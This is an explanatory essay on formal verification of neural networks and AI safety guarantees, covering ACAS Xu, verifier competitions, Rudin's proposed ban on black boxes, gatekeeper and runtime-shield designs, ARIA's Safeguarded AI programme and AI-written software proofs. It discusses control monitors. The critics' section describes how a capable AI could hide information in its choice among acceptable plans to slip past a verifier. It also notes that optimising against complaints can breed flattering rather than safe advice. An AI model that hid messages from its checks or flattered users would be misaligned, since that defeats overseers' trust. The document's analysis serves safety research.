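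*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) cites a finding that only nine of the 45 networks met all their safety constraints after ordinary training. The paper adds a final step to each network to correct any output that breaks a constraint. All 45 corrected networks are guaranteed to meet the constraints, and the 36 that had failed kept an accuracy of 100%. A guarantee can therefore leave measured accuracy unchanged when the constraints are few and precise.

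However, these proofs all cover only one step at a time, and a collision results from a sequence of advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety guarantee has to include how the aircraft move.

Years of proofs about individual pieces of advice from the ACAS Xu neural networks had left open whether the system prevents collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, rounded the aircraft's positions and headings to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to find situations that lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Even under these favourable assumptions, the networks were unsafe. The networks belong to an early prototype, so this doesn't show that aircraft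 in service are unsafe.

### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition is a good guide to what verifiers can do. The largest network in both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and the 2026 contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026.

| Task | Parameters, at most | Inputs, at most | Checks | Proved | Refuted |
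|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 keeps its answer when pixels change | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| A generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| A classifier of 100 categories resists small changes | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| A road-sign classifier resists small changes | 1.8 million | about 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
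| ACAS Xu gives acceptable advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| A sentence classifier resists rewording | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| A drone controller is stable | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 checks allow only a single pixel to change, and the 68-million-parameter picture generator has only five inputs. Transformers are much harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

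The sentence classifier is also much smaller than a language model. A separate large network turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes them as input. If the large network turns a reworded sentence into numbers outside the range that the verifier checked, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Verifiers can also have bugs, so a deterministic guarantee is only as reliable as the software that produced it. In 2026, eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want every program to produce proofs that other software can check.

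### How little robustness guarantees

A classifier can be robust to small changes in a picture and still be inaccurate. One that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Proofs about test images don't cover new ones. A verifier can check whether small changes to a new picture would alter the network's label, but not whether the label is correct.

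The changes that proofs cover can also be much smaller than those a system will meet in use. In one task in the 2026 competition, verifiers have to prove that an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The best verifiers proved this in 93 of 100 cases, but a working robot's camera moves much further than this every second.

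Robustness also doesn't make a policy's goal a good one. A controller that reliably steers towards the wrong place would still count as robust.

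## Requiring verifiability of the model or of its output

Training a network to be certified lowers its accuracy. Instead of requiring certification, a regulator could require a check on each answer or action before anyone relies on it.

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin proposes a requirement on the model: black boxes would be banned in high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. In the 2019 version of her paper, she suggests that a company that sold a black box anyway could be held accountable, perhaps for false advertising. Her weaker proposal would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of transparency, and the organisation would have to try interpretable methods to get the figures.

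Rudin's later statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, limits the ban to tabular data with uncertain outcomes. The ban would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. Rudin would allow exceptions where the model is always right or where people can easily check the result.

The ban would reduce accuracy only slightly, because a black box stays legal wherever it is clearly better. Performance can't fall by much more than the difference the regulator treats as negligible. The main drawbacks are the work of finding a simple model and the lost profits of companies that charge for each prediction. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that then become public. She also warns that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work.

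A stricter rule that allowed only readable models would reduce performance more. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of interpretable models in medicine, describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest. The readable one catches 75% of cases and the opaque one 85%, so among 1,000 patients who have an arrest, the opaque model would identify 100 more. Rudin's ban would let the hospital use the opaque model unless it raised so many more false alarms that it was no better overall.

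The paper replies that such gaps often reflect too little investment in interpretable models, which would mean that more effort to find good ones could narrow the gaps. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the opposing view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque.

### Who searches, how hard and within what tolerance

Rudin puts the burden of searching on the company, but her two versions of the ban set different requirements. The 2019 wording makes a black box illegal if an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so a company could be in breach because of a model that an outsider finds a year later. The Senate wording allows a black box only if no such model "can be constructed", so the company has to show that any search would fail.

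An exact solver can show that no seven-leaf tree over a fixed list of yes-or-no inputs is accurate enough. Nobody can show this for interpretable models in general, because "interpretable" has no fixed definition. A workable rule would therefore have to specify which methods a company must try and how much computing it must use.

The company also has a reason to search badly for a simple model. It could run CART with default settings, report a poor score and keep selling its black box. Rudin expects fear of criticism to discourage this. A stronger safeguard would be to let outsiders submit rival models to a regulator that holds the test data. The American standards agency NIST already tests face-recognition algorithms that anyone may submit, and Rudin wants it to test other kinds of algorithm too.

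The rule also needs a tolerance. Suppose a black box and a small tree are equally accurate but disagree on a tenth of borrowers. On 2,000 test loans, the black box will score higher by luck about half the time, and a rule that required the tree to at least match its score would then fail to ban it. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the rule would fail only about 8% of the time. In exchange, the regulator accepts that some of the simple models really are up to a point less accurate than the black boxes they replace.

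The ban also weakens as black boxes improve. Tabular foundation models outperform readable additive models by more than earlier black boxes did, so if the ban allows for only a small loss in performance, it would forbid fewer black boxes now than in 2019.

### Whether transparency is the right test

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that understanding a model's internals is neither necessary nor sufficient for deploying it safely. They consider it unnecessary where someone can check the outputs independently. Societies license surgeons without a theory of how their brains reach decisions, and rely on examinations, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw the licence.

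Transparency is insufficient because people can use a transparent system outside its proper domain, fail to monitor it or give those affected no way to appeal. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal representations revealed hazards and how well its outputs did. They also cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that only 62 had a prospective study of their performance after release.

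They would instead require each use to have a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. Each of these six items gets a score of 0 or 1, and the overall score is the lowest of them, so one missing item blocks deployment. They call this *calibrated verification*, which is much broader than proof because clinical trials and appeals also count as checks.

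A defender of interpretable models can reply that the 53-point gap concerns attempts to look inside an opaque network. With a scorecard, a person reads the same numbers that produce the answer, so anyone who finds a mistake can correct it directly. Rudin also distrusts explanations of black boxes, so she partly agrees with Konrad and colleagues.

The exception for outputs that people can check also excludes many of the decisions Rudin has in mind. For example, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The comparison with surgeons is also weaker for these decisions, because there are no surgeons whose reasoning people can fully inspect, whereas a readable credit model may be nearly as accurate as an opaque one.

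A readable model also makes appeals easier. Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common in the data entered into COMPAS. A defendant who can see a three-rule model can work out whether a wrong number of prior offences changed the result.

Defenders of transparent models should still concede that transparency isn't sufficient. Rules fitted to one Florida county may fail elsewhere or ten years later, and someone has to monitor the results to notice. Rudin herself asks for careful testing and published results in her Senate statement. Konrad and colleagues concede in turn that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives.

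### Gatekeepers and shields

If a policy requires only the output to be verifiable, developers can keep an opaque model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the chance that it doesn't. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan belongs to this family.

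A *gatekeeper* uses these parts to allow only actions that come with a proof. A *runtime shield* replaces an unsafe action with a safe one while the system is running. One such design, the black-box simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the advanced controller doesn't need a proof that it will always be safe. A monitor only has to check, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety.

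In a car, the cautious controller might brake as hard as possible. A neural network can then drive the car in any way, as long as full braking would still stop it in time. This requires one general proof about braking and a quick check at each step, instead of a proof about the whole journey. It avoids the growing overestimates that make many multi-step proofs fail.

### How caution removes options

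The proof often depends on values that engineers don't know exactly, such as how well tyres grip the road. They can make the world model cover every plausible value, which researchers call a *sound over-approximation*. The proof then holds whatever the true value is, but the gatekeeper also blocks actions that would have been safe.

Suppose a gatekeeper must prove that the car from the earlier braking example can always stop within 30 metres. Ignoring reaction time, the highest speed it can approve is √(2μg × 30), where μ is now the lowest grip the world model allows.

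| World model | Lowest grip (μ) | Highest approved speed | Time to drive 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is dry | 0.7 | 20.3 m/s | 8 minutes |
| The road may be wet but not icy | 0.4 | 15.3 m/s | 11 minutes |
| The road may be icy | 0.1 | 7.7 m/s | 22 minutes |

If the engineers can't rule out ice, the car drives at 7.7 metres per second even on a dry summer day. The restriction forbids most of the speeds that are safe on a dry road, though it doesn't make the network less accurate. A sensor that rules out ice would recover most of the lost time, but the proof would then depend on the sensor.

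People are harder to model than roads. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. If that set allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, the car has to drive very slowly past every bus stop.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of proving that a virus can't infect people. One could check whether any of the virus's proteins might help it enter a human cell, and forbid the virus if so. This check avoids simulating a whole body, but would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, which need to enter cells too.

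### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a gatekeeper. The programme's original thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed adapting leading AI models to help experts write world models, to search for proofs and to train networks that are easier to verify. It therefore set requirements for the model as well as for its actions. If verification failed, a backup policy with stronger guarantees but lower performance would take over. The programme aimed to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid.

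Dalrymple argued that rival AI developers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside verified systems. The two main economic conditions were that the arrangement last less than 15 years and that verified systems capture more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. One reader called this a "95% safety tax".

However, the 5% is a condition for cooperation in a simple game-theoretic model, not a forecast. The loss is also temporary, because the plan is to use verified systems to defend against rogue AI until it is safe to use AI without the restriction. If verified systems capture a share a of the value for T years, and developers capture all of it afterwards, the share of total value they keep is

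a(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ,

where γ = 1/1.0533 discounts each later year by the interest rate that Dalrymple used.

| Scenario | Share captured during the wait | Length of wait | Share of total value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 3% | 30 years | 23% |
| Limits for cooperation | 5% | 15 years | 49% |
| Perception if the programme succeeds | 6% | 13 years | 54% |
| Reality if the programme succeeds | 16.9% | 10 years | 66% |

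(The thesis rounds the 16.9% to 20% in its main chart.) Under these assumptions, even the 5% case loses about half of the total value, not 95%. But the shares and waiting times are judgements, and the result depends heavily on assuming that full value becomes available after the wait.

In May 2026 the programme's current director, Nora Ammann, published a new *Safeguarded AI* thesis. AI had advanced faster than expected, and a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. The first application is cybersecurity.

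The cancelled part was supposed to show that a learned controller with proven safety limits could outperform uncertified ones. Without that demonstration, the estimates of economic value remain untested. ARIA still hopes to extend the tools to controllers for energy, transport and medical devices.

### Critics of guaranteed safe AI

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the proofs cover only a simplified model of the world. He points out that engineers had a guarantee about the Perseverance lander's onboard software but none about the physical process of landing on Mars. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model has to be accurate but need not be exact. For example, it can correctly bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. If sensor readings start to contradict the model, a monitor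 can hand control to a backup.

This answers the demand for exactness but doesn't help with events that nobody thought to include. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich argues that safety in an open world can't be proved, because a proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. A monitor helps only if the contradiction shows up before the harm and the backup still works in the new situation. According to the reply, every approach to AI safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

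Dickson also expects any guarantee to cover only short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how a guarantee weakens over time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% over ten steps and 37% over 1,000.

The published reply is that short guarantees are still useful, because the system can stop or switch to a safe mode whenever the next verification fails. But renewing a ten-step guarantee 100 times gives an overall guarantee of only 37%, unless the checks in between catch some of the world model's errors.

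A very capable AI could also hide something dangerous in a solution that passes the check. If 1,024 plans are all acceptable, its choice among them can carry ten bits of hidden information. The suggested defence is to require a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer. This would remove even more options, since most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions.

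*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots. It recommends gatekeepers for systems that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains.

### AI-written proofs about software

Expert labour used to be the main cost of verifying software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

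The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the tested programs do not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

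Nobody has to read these proofs or trust Claude, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the AI try again, as Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025). A rule requiring verifiable models would exclude Claude, which is neither readable nor certified, but a rule requiring a checked proof for each program would let developers use all of its ability.

AI systems also need much less human guidance for this work than they used to. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that an earlier version of Claude Code could complete many proof steps but needed an expert to guide it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results.

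The comparison with seL4 overstates how much cheaper verification has become, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs only rule out crashes and similar failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the new proofs apply to 239 particular test programs running in a modelled computer. They guarantee nothing about library code that no test reaches.

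### Why code is easier to specify than advice

The claim "this program never crashes" has an exact meaning. Engineers design processors to follow written rules for every instruction, so most of the world model for a program already exists. Some programs also have a published standard to meet. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its official format.

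"This chatbot never gives harmful advice" has no such definition. Advice to take aspirin could help one reader but endanger another who has a bleeding ulcer, so a specification would have to cover the reader's health as well as the text. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from an opaque network.

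Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm, such as whether users complain. But a system that optimises hard to minimise complaints may learn to give pleasant advice instead of safe advice. This is an example of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Proofs that are easier to produce therefore help most where someone can already write down what the output must do. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. Some open-ended tasks contain parts with precise requirements. If a hospital asks an AI system to design an insulin pump, it can require a proof that the pump's software never exceeds the maximum dose, but it can't get a similar proof that the system gives good advice on which patients should use the pump.
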